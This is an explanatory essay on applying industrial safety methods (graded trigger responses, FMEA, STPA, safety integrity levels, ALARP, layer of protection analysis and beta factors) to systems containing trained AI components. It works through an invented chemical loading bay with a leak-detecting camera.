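# Graded risk responses and other industrial safety practices for deployed AI systems

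## What industrial risk management assumes and what a learned component is

Mines, chemical plants and railways share a set of safety practices. Engineers estimate the risk before work starts, install several safeguards against the same accident, and write down what staff must do if conditions get worse. Companies now put software trained on data into such places, and into cars and hospitals, and someone has to decide which of these practices still work there.

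One of these practices is the graded response, a set of predetermined actions that become stronger as measured risk rises. Mining companies write theirs down as trigger action response plans. *Trigger Action Response Plans (TARPs) in Underground Coal Mines* (Cliff, 2009) sets out the levels below for coal that heats up by itself in the worked-out parts of a mine and can start a fire or an explosion.

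| Level | Condition | What the mine does |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Gas readings in the usual range for that place | Carries on working and monitoring |
| Advisory | Something is not normal | Confirms the reading, samples more often and in more places, inspects the seals, prepares to pump in inert gas |
| Alert | Things are getting worse and the controls are not working | Pumps in inert gas to displace the oxygen, prepares to seal the area, makes equipment safe to leave, tracks where everyone is |
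| Evacuate | The risk is no longer acceptable | Brings everyone out, seals the area, adds the sampling points that a later decision to return will need |

A level's trigger is the measurable condition that starts it. Federal law, reproduced in eCFR's *Actions for excessive methane*, sets numerical triggers for methane in American coal mines. At 1.0 percent methane in a working place, the mine must switch off electrical equipment in the affected area, adjust the ventilation at once and stop all other work until the reading falls below 1.0 percent. At 1.5 percent, everyone except a few people the statute exempts must leave, and the mine must disconnect the power at its source. Gas monitors designed so that they cannot ignite the gas may stay on at both levels.

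### Hazard, risk and protection

Methane in a mine roadway is a hazard, a condition that can lead to harm. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft safety standards, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The probability depends on how often people are exposed to the hazard, whether a dangerous event occurs, and whether anyone can then avoid or limit the harm. The risk can therefore be low even in a mine where methane is always present, provided that its concentration stays low, sparks are kept away from it and people can get out.

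The same guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, where the tolerable level is whatever a society accepts in a given context. It also warns against the common reading of "safe" as protected from all hazards, since a safe product protects people only from recognized ones. This limit matters more for trained software than for most machinery, because unrecognized hazards are a large part of the trouble with trained software.

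Industrial risk management is a cycle. Engineers identify who will use the system and how, including foreseeable misuse, then list the hazards, estimate the risk from each and compare it with the tolerable level. If the risk is too high, they reduce it and assess again. ISO/IEC rank designs that remove the hazard first, guards and protective devices second, and instructions to the user last. The ranking comes from experience, because guards can fail, workers can bypass them, and people do not always follow instructions. Once the system is in service, staff monitor it for anomalies and wear and use what they find to reassess the risk.

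A graded response comes fairly late in this cycle, because its triggers cannot make up for carelessly chosen controls. WorkSafe WA, the Western Australian regulator, tells mines in its *Principal mining hazard management plan* to write the response only after a thorough risk assessment has confirmed which controls work best against the hazard.

A protection layer is a safeguard meant to stop an accident even if the other safeguards fail. A safe state is a condition that staff or automatic equipment can bring the system into, and in which the hazard is under control. RSHQ's *Methane Management in Underground Coal Mines* reports that five mines in Queensland added gas monitors that cut the power to the coal-cutting machine when methane reaches a level set in the trigger action response plan. The monitor and its switch form the protection layer. The machine without power is the safe state, because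 it can no longer ignite the methane that is still there.

### An invented loading bay

The rest of the argument uses an example plant small enough to work through numerically. The plant and all its figures are invented.

Road tankers load a flammable chemical at a bay in a chemical works. Now and then a coupling or hose leaks, and the leak gives off gas that can catch fire. The details are these:

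- The bay has 0.5 leaks a year.
- If nothing isolates the leak, meaning that no valve shuts off the supply, the chance of ignition is 0.1.
- A person is in the bay half the time, and the example counts a fire with someone present as a death.
- The company's target for this hazard is at most 1 death in 10,000 years.

Two devices monitor for leaks, and either can independently close the supply valve, which is the safe state. A fixed gas detector measures the gas concentration at its location and closes the valve when the concentration exceeds a set value. A camera with trained software closes the valve when the software classifies the image as a leak. The company sensibly wants the camera because it covers the whole bay, while the detector responds only to gas that reaches it, and wind can carry a plume away from it.

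### What a learned component is

The software in the camera is a learned component, a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by engineers. To train it, people collect pictures of the bay and label each "leak" or "no leak". A training procedure then adjusts a large set of numbers in the software until its answers mostly agree with the labels, without anyone writing down what a leak looks like.

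An ordinary part has a written specification of what it must do, and engineers check the part against it. For a learned component, the set of training examples is the specification, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). It is always incomplete, because no one can collect an example of every possible input. Safety therefore depends on an assumption of smoothness, roughly that an input between known examples will produce an output between theirs. Smoothness is hard to ensure for some kinds of learned component.

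The gaps also tend to fall in rare but critical conditions. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Indian edition of an ISO and IEC technical report, describes how common cases reinforce a model and pull it away from rarer but equally real behaviour, so that it can overlook extreme and critical conditions. At the loading bay, the company can collect millions of pictures of ordinary working days, but it has few of leaks because one happens only every couple of years.

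A system can also learn the wrong cue in training. The National Academies report that a system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background as critical evidence for a bear. Such a system would look excellent if tested on more pictures of bears in snow. A leak camera could make a similar mistake if, say, most of its training pictures of leaks came from one staged exercise on a wet day.

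Errors of this kind differ in three ways from the failures that safety engineers know best, such as a valve that sticks because its parts have worn. First, the camera's error depends on the input. The valve sticks more or less regardless of which tanker is at the bay, but the same software, on working hardware, recognizes one plume and misses the next because the light has changed. Second, the error can be silent, since a camera that misses a leak gives the same output as on a day without one. A stuck valve can also go unnoticed, but a technician finds it by ordering the valve to close and watching what happens. The equivalent test for the camera is a staged leak, which covers only the light, weather and shape of plume on that day. Third, valves wear out one at a time, but the same trained software installed in forty bays has the same blind spots in all forty.

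A mistake in ordinary program code also has these traits, but the remedy is different from that for a learned component. A programmer can compare the code with its specification, find the faulty line, correct it and work out what else that line affects. The camera has no faulty line to find, because the same numbers jointly produce all its answers, right and wrong.

IEC 61508, the established standard for electronic safety functions, grades them by required reliability into four safety integrity levels. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, points out that the standard's techniques do not handle "black box" software, whose inner workings are hard to analyze. Statistical evaluation could in theory replace those techniques, but Ladkin reports that it was still controversial for safety-related software.

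Ladkin also recounts the best-known accident of this type, in which an experimental Uber car struck and killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car's system had sensed her, but it kept changing and resetting its classification of her and the bicycle in the five seconds before the collision. The manufacturer's braking system might have served as a further protection layer, but it was switched off in favour of Uber's own, which braked only a fraction of a second before impact. Inspecting the car for broken parts would not have explained why the classification kept changing.

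### Seven assumptions

The practices described above depend on assumptions that usually hold for valves, relays and gas detectors. Seven of these assumptions matter most when the system includes a learned component. Some of them are doubtful even in mines.

1. Ways of failing can be listed. A valve can stick open, stick shut, close too slowly or leak when closed, and an engineer can plan for each. The camera's failures are as various as the scenes in front of it. The National Academies describe many of the places where learned components work as open worlds, in which new kinds of object turn up even under the conditions for which engineers designed the system. Detectors for novelty help, but they miss an object that differs from the familiar ones in some respect that never varied in the training data.

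2. Failure rates are stable and measurable. If a manufacturer has watched thousands of valves for years, next year's failures will probably resemble last year's. The share of leaks that a camera misses belongs to the camera and its surroundings together, and it can change while the software stays the same. Medical imaging systems give the National Academies their example: error rates rise when a system trained at a university hospital moves to one with a very different mix of patients, such as military veterans or people from rural areas. Engineers call such a difference between the data in training or testing and the data in use a distribution shift.

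3. The indicator tracks the hazard. A graded response acts on a measurement, and the measurement may be a poor stand-in for the danger. Cliff notes that a rising gas concentration underground can mean a hotter fire, a larger one or merely less fresh air in the sample. Before the explosion at the Moura No. 2 mine in August 1994, carbon monoxide in a newly sealed section stood no higher than after earlier sealings. It was, however, rising more than four times as fast. For the camera, the obvious indicator is the confidence score that the software attaches to each answer, and that number comes from the same training as the answer it is supposed to check.

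4. Risk rises slowly enough to act. Cliff names this among the common reasons why mines write weak plans. Bakken, Chapin and Abrahams, in *Trigger action response plan development and optimisation at the Bingham Canyon Mine*, describe a plan that came close to its limit. The mine, in Utah, would clear its lower pit once radar data predicted the collapse of an unstable slope within 24 hours. When some 330,000 tonnes came down in October 2019, the collapse arrived earlier than the predictions, and for the last two hours the slope had moved too fast for the radar to measure. Everyone was out by then, but the mine has since moved the trigger to 36 hours. A slope at least gives some warning. A camera can go from reliable to useless as soon as the sun drops into its field of view.

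5. Layers fail independently. Two safeguards are worth much more than one only if the failure of the first leaves the second as likely to work as before. A common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several protection layers at once, takes that benefit away. In the loading bay both devices close the same valve, so a stuck valve defeats them together. Layers can also interfere with one another. NSW Resources' *Workers exposed to elevated levels of methane* describes an Australian mine with about 150 people underground where an electrical fault stopped one of two sets of main fans and the back-up power failed to start. The fans at the other shaft kept running as programmed, and they drew methane out of waste workings into the roadways.

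6. A safe state exists. For the coal-cutting machine it is no power, and for the loading bay a closed valve. It is less obvious for mine fans, which people need most when something has gone wrong. In the accident that NSW Resources investigated, workers withdrew to the underground meal room, the entrance of their section or the bottom of the shaft. The mine's plan did not require anyone to go straight to the surface, although methane was spreading through the mine. Many learned components have no "off" that is harmless in every situation: a car that stops dead in a fast lane has only exchanged one hazard for another.

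7. Repair restores a known condition. A fitter who replaces a worn valve with a new one of the same type gets back a part whose behaviour is on record. Retraining the camera on the plume it missed changes numbers that also shape its answer to every other picture, so it may now miss leaks that it used to catch. Software that keeps learning in service is harder still to vouch for, because, as the Bureau of Indian Standards text explains, its behaviour moves step by step away from the behaviour that engineers tested.

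## Finding the hazards and setting a tolerable level of risk

Engineers use a risk assessment to determine how much their safeguards must reduce the estimated risk to reach a tolerable level. A learned component in the system makes it harder to list all the hazards and to defend the estimate.

The team first has to decide where the system ends. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study by the safety consultancy Adelard for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), describes a boundary around the technology alone as limited. A wider boundary also includes operators, procedures and the work done before installation. At the loading bay, it would include the operator who can reopen the valve and the people who labelled the training pictures.

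### Broken parts and unsafe commands

In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each part of a system can fail, with the cause and effect of each failure. Many teams also score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores to decide which failures to deal with first.

At the loading bay, this works well for most of the equipment. The valve can stick open, and the effect column shows that this defeats both devices. The camera can lose power, its lens can get dirty, or its picture can freeze. For the software, the team writes "classifies a leak as no leak". The effect is clear, but almost anything about the picture could be the cause, so the entry, though correct, doesn't help the team much.

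Specialists have tried to give such entries more content. Chambers (2025), in *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems*, adapts FMEA to a factory vehicle that steers itself by camera and laser. Chambers works for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, though the proposal is not its policy. One entry covers a vision system that misreads its surroundings in unfamiliar light and fails to detect a person. It scores 9 for severity, 5 for frequency and 7 for detection, which multiply to 315, the highest of four entries. A malicious attack on the sensors scores 10, 2 and 8, or 160. The frequency scores are judgements, and the ranking depends on them. If the frequency score for misreading were 2 instead of 5, the product would be 126 and the entry would fall from first to last.

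Chambers also adapts the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team applies guide words such as "more" or "less" to each quantity in a process and discusses what could go wrong. The new guide words include "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift". Under "misinterpretation", the worksheet lists a vehicle that mistakes a reflective floor for open space. These prompts help people think of more causes, but they cannot show that the list is complete.

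System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from commands instead of parts. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes it as a systematic way to identify how complex systems can become unsafe. The analyst names the losses to prevent, diagrams who or what controls each process and what feedback they receive, and then checks every command for four kinds of unsafe control action. Finally, the analyst works out why a controller might take each unsafe action. The table applies STPA to the loading bay.

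| Unsafe control action | At the loading bay | A possible cause with every part working |
|---|---|---|
| No command when the situation calls for one | Gas leaks and the camera leaves the valve open | Low sun hides the plume |
| A command that itself creates a hazard | The camera shuts the valve at full flow with no leak, and the pressure surge strains the hose | Steam from a drain looks like gas |
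| A command too early, too late or out of order | The valve closes a minute after the leak starts | The software recognizes only large plumes |
| A command that ends too soon or lasts too long | The operator reopens the valve while gas remains | The camera shows "no leak" because thin gas is invisible to it |

Everything in these rows can happen without a broken part, and an FMEA could easily miss the last three. STPA also covers the operator, who may switch the camera off after a week of false closures. However, STPA does not give frequencies or reveal which pictures the software will get wrong. An analyst has to think of low sun before adding it to the table. STPA is also a poor way to find out how often valves wear out, so the company has good reason to do both STPA and FMEA.

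### From 0.025 deaths a year to SIL 2

The next step is to estimate the risk with no safeguard in place. For the loading bay, engineers multiply the leaks per year by the chance of ignition and by the share of the time that someone is present:

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.025 deaths a year

That is one death in 40 years, or 0.025 a year. The company's target is one in 10,000 years, or 0.0001 a year. The safeguards therefore have to reduce the risk by a factor of 250 (0.025 / 0.0001). Together they may fail to isolate at most one leak in 250, a probability of failure on demand of 0.004, where a "demand" is a leak.

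IEC 61508 sorts such requirements into its four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions that have to act only rarely, the ranges are these:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.1 to 0.01 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.01 to 0.001 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.001 to 0.0001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.0001 to 0.00001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

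A factor of 250 falls in SIL 2. For functions that work continuously, the standard uses dangerous failures per hour instead. In both cases the level applies to a complete safety function, from the sensor to the valve, so a supplier's description of a product as "a SIL 2 camera" is incomplete. Designers decide separately how to divide the factor of 250 among the detector, the camera and the valve.

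The required level depends on the estimates used to calculate it. If the chance of ignition were actually 0.5, the factor would be 1,250 and the requirement SIL 3. The camera can also change the estimates. Suppose its false closures strain the hoses enough to cause another 0.5 leaks a year. The unprotected risk would double to 0.05 and the factor would rise to 500, so the camera would have increased the risk reduction needed. This is a good reason to finish the hazard list before calculating the level.

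Even when a company meets its target, British law expects it to keep reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means until further reduction would cost grossly more than it gains. Suppose the bay just meets its target, will run for 20 years, and could halve its remaining risk with one more device. The device would prevent 0.00005 deaths a year, or 0.001 over the 20 years. Assume, for illustration, that the company values preventing a death at £2 million and takes "grossly more" to mean ten times the benefit. The benefit is then worth £2,000, so the company should buy the device at £5,000 but may refuse it at £100,000.

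ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), an earlier study by Adelard, notes that new and complex technology adds risks. To meet the ALARP test, the operator will therefore very likely have to show that the AI component is necessary and that nothing simpler could do the same job. At the loading bay, the obvious alternative is a few more gas detectors, so the company would have to show that these could not do nearly as well as the camera.

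### Random failures, systematic failures and trained models

Once a safety function has a level, someone must show that the equipment meets it. Engineers do this differently for hardware and software because the two fail in different ways.

Hardware fails partly at random, through wear, corrosion or a faulty batch of parts, and makers can count the failures. For example, a type of valve might stick open 0.004 times a year, according to its maker's records. If the owner tests it once a year, a valve that sticks will have been stuck for half a year on average by the next test. The chance that it is stuck when a leak occurs is therefore about 0.004 × 0.5 = 0.002. Testing every six months halves that to 0.001.

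Software failures are systematic, meaning that a mistake in the code produces the same wrong result whenever the same circumstances recur, and only a design change removes it. Preventing mistakes therefore works better than counting failures, so the standard calls for more rigorous development as the level rises. The methods include static analysis, in which tools examine code without running it, and formal verification, which proves mathematically that the code meets its specification.

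The link between this rigour and a failure probability is weaker than the table of levels suggests. The 2021 ONR study found a lack of theory connecting the results of particular techniques with the properties that matter in the finished system. The standards rest largely on expert judgement. Ordinary software assurance has the same weakness, but its experts can at least draw on decades of similar systems.

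Neither route suits a trained model. Its failures are systematic in principle, since a model that no longer learns will normally repeat its mistake on the same picture. But Adelard points out that in practice nobody can characterize all the inputs that cause failures, so it is more practical to treat the failures as if they were random. The failure rate then depends on the mix of inputs. Suppose the camera had to meet the target alone, and it misses 20 percent of leaks in low sun and none at other times. If 2 percent of leaks happen in low sun, it misses 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004 of all leaks and just meets the target. If the works then moves more deliveries to the evening, so that 20 percent of leaks happen in low sun, the camera misses 0.04 of all leaks, which is ten times too high.

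In rigorous development of conventional software, each stage gives engineers a chance to find faults from the stage before. Adelard considers this unlikely to be possible for most trained models, because nobody can trace the intended behaviour through to the numbers that produce it. Static analysis is still useful for showing that the program running the model will not crash, but it gives no assurance that the model will recognize a leak.

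### Khlaaf's critique

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), written for the security company Trail of Bits, contains the most thorough objection to borrowing these methods. FMEA assumes that a system's parts have clear functions and measured failure rates. Khlaaf argues that this part-by-part method is the wrong tool for measuring AI safety or discovering new harms, because AI failures come from the design and from interactions across the whole system. She considers software safety methods closer to what is needed but sees two obstacles. Nobody can quantify a large model's failures as engineers do for control equipment, which makes it difficult to set a tolerable risk. The usual techniques for gaining confidence in software also do not transfer, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

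Khlaaf proposes first defining the operating conditions, meaning the places, users, inputs and uses for which the system is approved. Assessors would then work through those conditions category by category, rate each hazard for severity and frequency, add safeguards, and rate the hazard again. The method builds on a US military standard for system safety.

Khlaaf's case against FMEA is only partly convincing. Chambers's worksheets show that a team can enter misread scenes and contaminated training data as failure modes and reach sensible recommendations. But Chambers presents the worksheets as conceptual and the adapted methods as only an initial step, so they are not evidence that the team found the hazards that matter. FMEA seems usable for listing some of the hazards of a learned component, though Khlaaf is right that it cannot supply failure rates.

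She overstates the difficulty of setting numerical targets for systems with one narrow task. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) reports on a seven-month project in which regulators and nuclear companies worked through proposed uses of AI. In one proposal, a trained model inspects X-ray-type images of welds for defects such as pores. Its target is the existing industry standard, a 90 percent probability of detecting defects that need action, at 95 percent confidence. So a learned component can have a numerical target, provided the task and the images are well defined.

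But 90 percent detection means missing up to one defect in ten, which is a reduction factor of 10. That is at the bottom of SIL 1 and far below 250. Other targets in the project were looser. For example, a model that judges how runny radioactive sludge is has a preliminary goal of two correct answers in three. These proposals also rely on people. Qualified staff decide how far to fill the sludge containers, and a radiographer reviews the welds in which the model finds actionable defects and samples the rest. The evidence therefore supports modest numerical claims for narrow components, but not a claim of SIL 2 for the camera by itself.

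Khlaaf's own remedy has the problem she identifies, because her hazard ratings need a frequency. Her template rates a skin-cancer classifier that performs badly on darker skin as "critical" and "probable", but she leaves how to determine such likelihoods outside the paper's scope. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) avoids the difficulty by grading a system without frequency, using the effect of its failure on safety functions and whether monitors or people would detect the failure. Failures with a significant effect get a medium rating if they are detectable and a high one if they are not.

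At the loading bay, a missed leak would rate high, while everyone present would notice an unnecessary closure. Rating failures this way is sensible for deciding where to focus effort, but it cannot replace the factor of 250, because an engineer cannot tell from a grade of "high" whether one miss in 20 is acceptable.

Khlaaf's strongest point is that reliability targets need defined operating conditions. The weld target is meaningful because it refers to particular defects in particular images, while a general claim that a model is "90 percent reliable" would not be. She also distinguishes safety from doing what the designers intended, since a system can meet its specification and still hurt people.

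### Harm from a system that works as designed

Carmakers have a standard for this problem, ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality*. It covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the function is not good enough for the situation, or when people misuse it in foreseeable ways. A camera that cannot pick out a pedestrian against a low sun is a typical case. The Uber car's unstable classifications in Tempe showed the same type of weakness. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards from faults in a vehicle's electronics.

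Engineers who follow ISO 21448 look for functional insufficiencies together with their triggering conditions. A functional insufficiency is a weakness in the system's specification or performance, such as poor recognition at low contrast. A triggering condition is a circumstance that turns the weakness into dangerous behaviour, such as sun behind the plume. The engineers can then improve the sensor or the software, or restrict the conditions in which the system operates. At the loading bay, the company could add an infrared camera or stop loading for the half hour before sunset.

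The standard also deals with scenarios that nobody has thought of. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Engineers change the design to address the known hazardous scenarios, then test the change. They search for unknown ones through road tests and simulations under varied conditions until the remaining risk meets a criterion set beforehand, and they keep looking for new hazards after release. This approach suits a learned component better than a list of part failures does. The stopping rule is its weak point, because a long search that finds nothing new may have covered the wrong scenarios. The search is also much easier for a carmaker with a large fleet than for a chemical plant that has one leak every two years.

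### Rules for machines and nuclear sites

Factory machinery raises the same issue. *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications* (Wolny, Vock and colleagues, 2025) examines uses such as monitoring the danger zone of a circular saw with a camera. Some of these systems already assist operators, and in future they could count as safety functions. Wolny and colleagues think machinery makers could adopt ideas from automotive standards, including ISO 21448.

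European law gives manufacturers less guidance on this than they might expect. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires an outside body to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour". Wolny and colleagues read this as excluding a model that stops learning before sale. Such a model may still need outside assessment if the EU has no harmonized standard for the product, meaning a technical standard that manufacturers can follow to gain a presumption of compliance. Under the AI Act as it stood in 2025, whether a safety component needed outside assessment determined whether it counted as "high-risk". A person-detecting camera on a saw could therefore leave the high-risk class when a standard was published, even though the danger to the person at the saw had not changed.

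Wolny and colleagues also found no argument in either law for why a machine that meets the requirements would be safe. The Commission's requests for new standards did not settle how detailed those standards must be. A manufacturer that follows every rule could still have to work out for itself how often the camera may miss a hand.

Under Britain's goal-based nuclear regulation, the operator has to show that risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and the law mostly leaves the method open. The 2021 ONR study found that this approach could accommodate AI. The principles were sound, including the demand for evidence of reliability, but the guidance beneath them needed new interpretation. For example, reliability evidence would have to be more statistical. Nuclear operators normally justify safety software by showing that it was produced to an excellent standard and by commissioning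 independent checks. The study left unclear what that standard would be for a trained model, or how anyone could check such a model completely. It also suggested that simply not allowing models to keep learning in service might solve the problem they pose.

ONR later made targeted improvements in response and commissioned a second phase of research, due to begin in April 2024. The 2021 study laid out a programme whose first phase was to take one to two years, but in March 2026 Adelard judged that the nuclear industry was still early in that phase. In 2021 Adelard illustrated four levels of "assurance challenge" based on how critical and how autonomous a system was. It now advises against discrete levels, because the difficulty of assurance depends increasingly on the kind of AI and on how well people can understand and test it.

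ONR itself says in its April 2026 report that established risk assessment methods can still be used to reduce the risks of systems with AI to ALARP. The project found no fundamental reason why the proposed uses would be incompatible with existing regulation, although ONR does not treat the report as a formal regulatory position. ONR also concedes much of Khlaaf's point. An assessment has no clear reference point when the system's requirements are incomplete, and there is often little real-world data for comparing AI with the alternatives. ONR expects operators to compare these options over the whole life of the plant and to account for new risks that the AI brings.

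When an AI's reliability is still very uncertain, ONR considers it prudent to start with stricter controls. Operators can then relax some of them if experience shows that they are unnecessarily burdensome. For the loading bay, that means planning the first months of operation as if the camera will miss leaks, and giving the camera credit towards the 250 only as evidence of its reliability accumulates.

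## Deciding what the learned component may do and what protects against its errors

The safeguards at the loading bay are together allowed to miss at most one leak in 250, and nothing so far justifies assuming the camera can meet that limit alone. The company must therefore decide how much control to give the camera and what else will catch its errors.

A learned component can have three roles. It can perform the safety function, as the camera does when it closes the valve. It can advise, for example by warning an operator while conventional equipment controls the valve. Or it can run part of the plant within limits that a conventional safety function enforces. For example, the works might also let trained software set the pump speed so that tankers fill faster, with a pressure switch that stops the pump at a set pressure, whatever speed the software has set.

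The older standards discourage the first of these roles. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) reads the software tables in IEC 61508 as advising against AI at SIL 2 or above, because AI makes it harder to show that software is correct, predictable and testable. It describes the related standards for railways, process plants and machinery as equally rigid. The bay needs SIL 2, but a designer could argue that the detector and the camera are two channels of one function, each with only a SIL 1 figure to meet. That argument works only if the two channels fail independently.

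### Usage levels and technology classes

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually called TR 5469, contains a more detailed scheme for sorting these roles. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition has the same text. The document is a technical report, so it informs developers without binding them, and it offers the scheme only as an example. The scheme has two axes. One is the usage level, which describes what the AI does in relation to the safety function.

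| Usage level | Meaning | A possible case at the loading bay |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | AI is part of the safety-related system and can make the function's decisions automatically | The camera closes the valve |
| A2 | AI is part of that system but cannot make those decisions, as in diagnostics | Trained software checks the gas detector's signal for signs of a fault |
| B1 | Engineers use AI only during development, and the resulting function can decide automatically | A trained tool writes the valve's control logic |
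| B2 | Engineers use AI only during development, and no automatic decision is possible | A trained tool suggests tests for that logic |
| C | AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | Trained software sets the pump speed, which changes how often leaks occur |
| D | AI is outside the safety function and cannot affect it, because of segregation and control of its behaviour | Trained software on a separate computer counts tankers |

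The other axis is the technology class. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review using existing functional safety standards. Class II covers AI that those standards only partly address, but for which engineers can identify other methods that supply the missing safety properties. Class III covers AI for which no known methods supply those properties. A single product can contain several classes. For example, the ordinary software libraries that run a neural network can be Class I, while the network itself is more likely to be Class II or III.

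Existing standards are enough for anything in Class I or at Level D. At the other levels, Class II needs additional requirements, and the report identifies no adequate set of methods for Class III. The report allows a component to keep learning in service only at Level D.

The camera is at Level A1, but its class is harder to determine. The choice between Class II and Class III depends on whether extra testing and monitoring would reduce the risk enough, and the report sets no numerical threshold for this. Two competent teams could therefore classify the same camera differently, and only one of them would consider the project feasible.

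The report puts AI in Level C if it clearly provides additional risk reduction and its failure is not critical to the acceptable level of risk. Calling the camera an extra does not meet the second condition if the company still relies on it to reach the required risk reduction. The bay needs risk reduced by a factor of 250, and if the gas detector misses 1 leak in 20, it provides only a factor of 20 without the camera.

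*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes a Norwegian project's design for a system that advises operators on ships that refuel with compressed hydrogen. One model estimates the leak rate from early sensor readings. A second forecasts how the gas will spread and gives a confidence range with each forecast. An independent shutdown system, built on conventional logic, closes the valves when hydrogen reaches the lowest concentration that can burn. On test data, the average error in the leak rate was 0.052 grams per second, but the data came from experiments in an open-ended channel because no public data set existed for the relevant room on a ship.

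Flehmig and colleagues place their adviser at Level D, but Level C seems a better fit. The forecasts are meant to let operators act early so that the shutdown system is needed less often, and the report's own example of Level C is AI that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. The classification matters because at Level D a developer need not take AI-specific safety measures and may let the model keep learning. The shutdown system does not use the adviser's output, which is the most important thing to get right. However, both use the same hydrogen sensors, so one faulty sensor could give the operators and the shutdown system false information at the same time.

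The design would be harder to copy with a camera because, as Flehmig and colleagues point out, a conventional controller may be unable to handle images reliably. The conventional safety function at the loading bay therefore needs its own sensor, which is one reason to keep the gas detector.

ISO and IEC are developing a technical specification, TS 22440, to succeed the report. DIN, the German standards institute, describes Part 1 as requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. The *New Work Item Proposal* from BSI, the British standards body, describes Part 2 as guidance, and Part 3 will consist of examples. According to BSI, a joint group of AI and functional safety specialists is writing the series. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC project record, and in October 2026 Flehmig and colleagues still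 described the standard as under development. Anyone buying a leak camera cannot yet ask the supplier to comply with TS 22440.

Carmakers already have their own document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, published in 2024. It covers both AI that malfunctions and AI that performs too poorly for the situation. ISO 26262 deals with the first problem and ISO 21448 with the second. ISO/PAS 8800 also covers deriving safety requirements, judging the training data, designing safeguards, testing, and gathering evidence for an overall safety argument. It applies only to road vehicles, so a chemical plant could borrow its methods but could not claim conformity.

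### Layer of protection analysis

Process companies commonly use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to decide whether their safeguards are sufficient. An analysis team takes one accident scenario at a time, each with one cause and one consequence, and estimates how often the cause occurs. It multiplies that frequency by each protection layer's probability of failing when needed. If the result is above the tolerable frequency, the plant needs another layer or a better one.

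The multiplication is valid only if each layer can stop the accident by itself, can be tested, and is not disabled by the cause of the accident or the failure of another layer. Many companies don't count a safeguard in the calculation if it fails more than one time in ten.

The ATLAS experiment at CERN, the particle physics laboratory, has this kind of separation. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) describes one system for routine control of the detector and a separate, redundant protection system that can bring equipment into a safe state without help from the first. LOPA still has a limit, because even independent layers may not cope with an event larger than the one engineers sized them for. Sakharov gives an example from September 2008, when an electrical fault in CERN's accelerator released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel, at a flow well above the worst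 credible case in an earlier risk analysis.

At the loading bay, suppose that the detector and the camera each miss 1 leak in 20, a probability of 0.05. If they miss leaks independently, the chance that both miss the same leak is:

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

That is 1 leak in 400, which meets the factor of 250. But both devices close the same valve, so strictly they are two sensors in one layer, and the team has to add the chance that the valve is stuck. With yearly tests that chance is 0.002, so the total rises to 0.0045 and the factor falls to 222. With tests every six months the total is 0.0035 and the factor is 286. The bay then has 0.025 × 0.0035 = 0.0000875 deaths a year, or about one in 11,400 years. The company narrowly meets its target, provided it tests the valve twice a year and the two sensors are independent.

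The camera can also lose its credit as a protection in particular scenarios. If a false closure by the camera strains a hose and the hose later leaks, the camera helped cause the accident, so the team should not assume that the camera will reliably protect against it.

### The beta factor

Reliability engineers describe shared failures with the beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause it has in common with the others. Suppose the beta factor for the detector and the camera is 10 percent. Each misses 0.05 of leaks, so the shared part is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, and each has another 0.045 that is its own. The chance that both miss is:

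0.1 × 0.05 + 0.045² = 0.005 + 0.002 = 0.007

The factor falls from 400 to about 142, and the bay no longer meets its target, although neither device has become worse. The table extends the calculation to more sensors, with a valve that the company tests every six months.

| Sensors | Chance that all miss a leak | Factor, sensors only | Factor with the valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector and camera, independent | 0.0025 | 400 | 286 |
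| Detector and camera, 10 percent shared | 0.0070 | 142 | 125 |
| A third sensor that misses 1 in 20 and shares the same 10 percent | 0.0051 | 196 | 164 |
| Any number of such sensors | At least 0.0050 | At most 200 | At most 167 |
| Detector and camera, 10 percent shared, plus an independent sensor that misses 1 in 10 | 0.0007 | 1,420 | 587 |

A mediocre sensor that fails for different reasons is more useful here than any number of better ones that share a weakness. To meet the factor of 250 with the valve included, the detector and the camera can share only about 1 percent of their failures.

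Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, proves the general form of this limit for a design that puts several safeguards around generative AI. Let γ be the probability of an event that can disable every layer at once, and let ε₁, ε₂ and so on be the probabilities that each layer misses a danger when that event has not happened. If the layers are otherwise independent, then:

chance that all miss ≤ γ + (1 − γ) × ε₁ × ε₂ × … × εₙ

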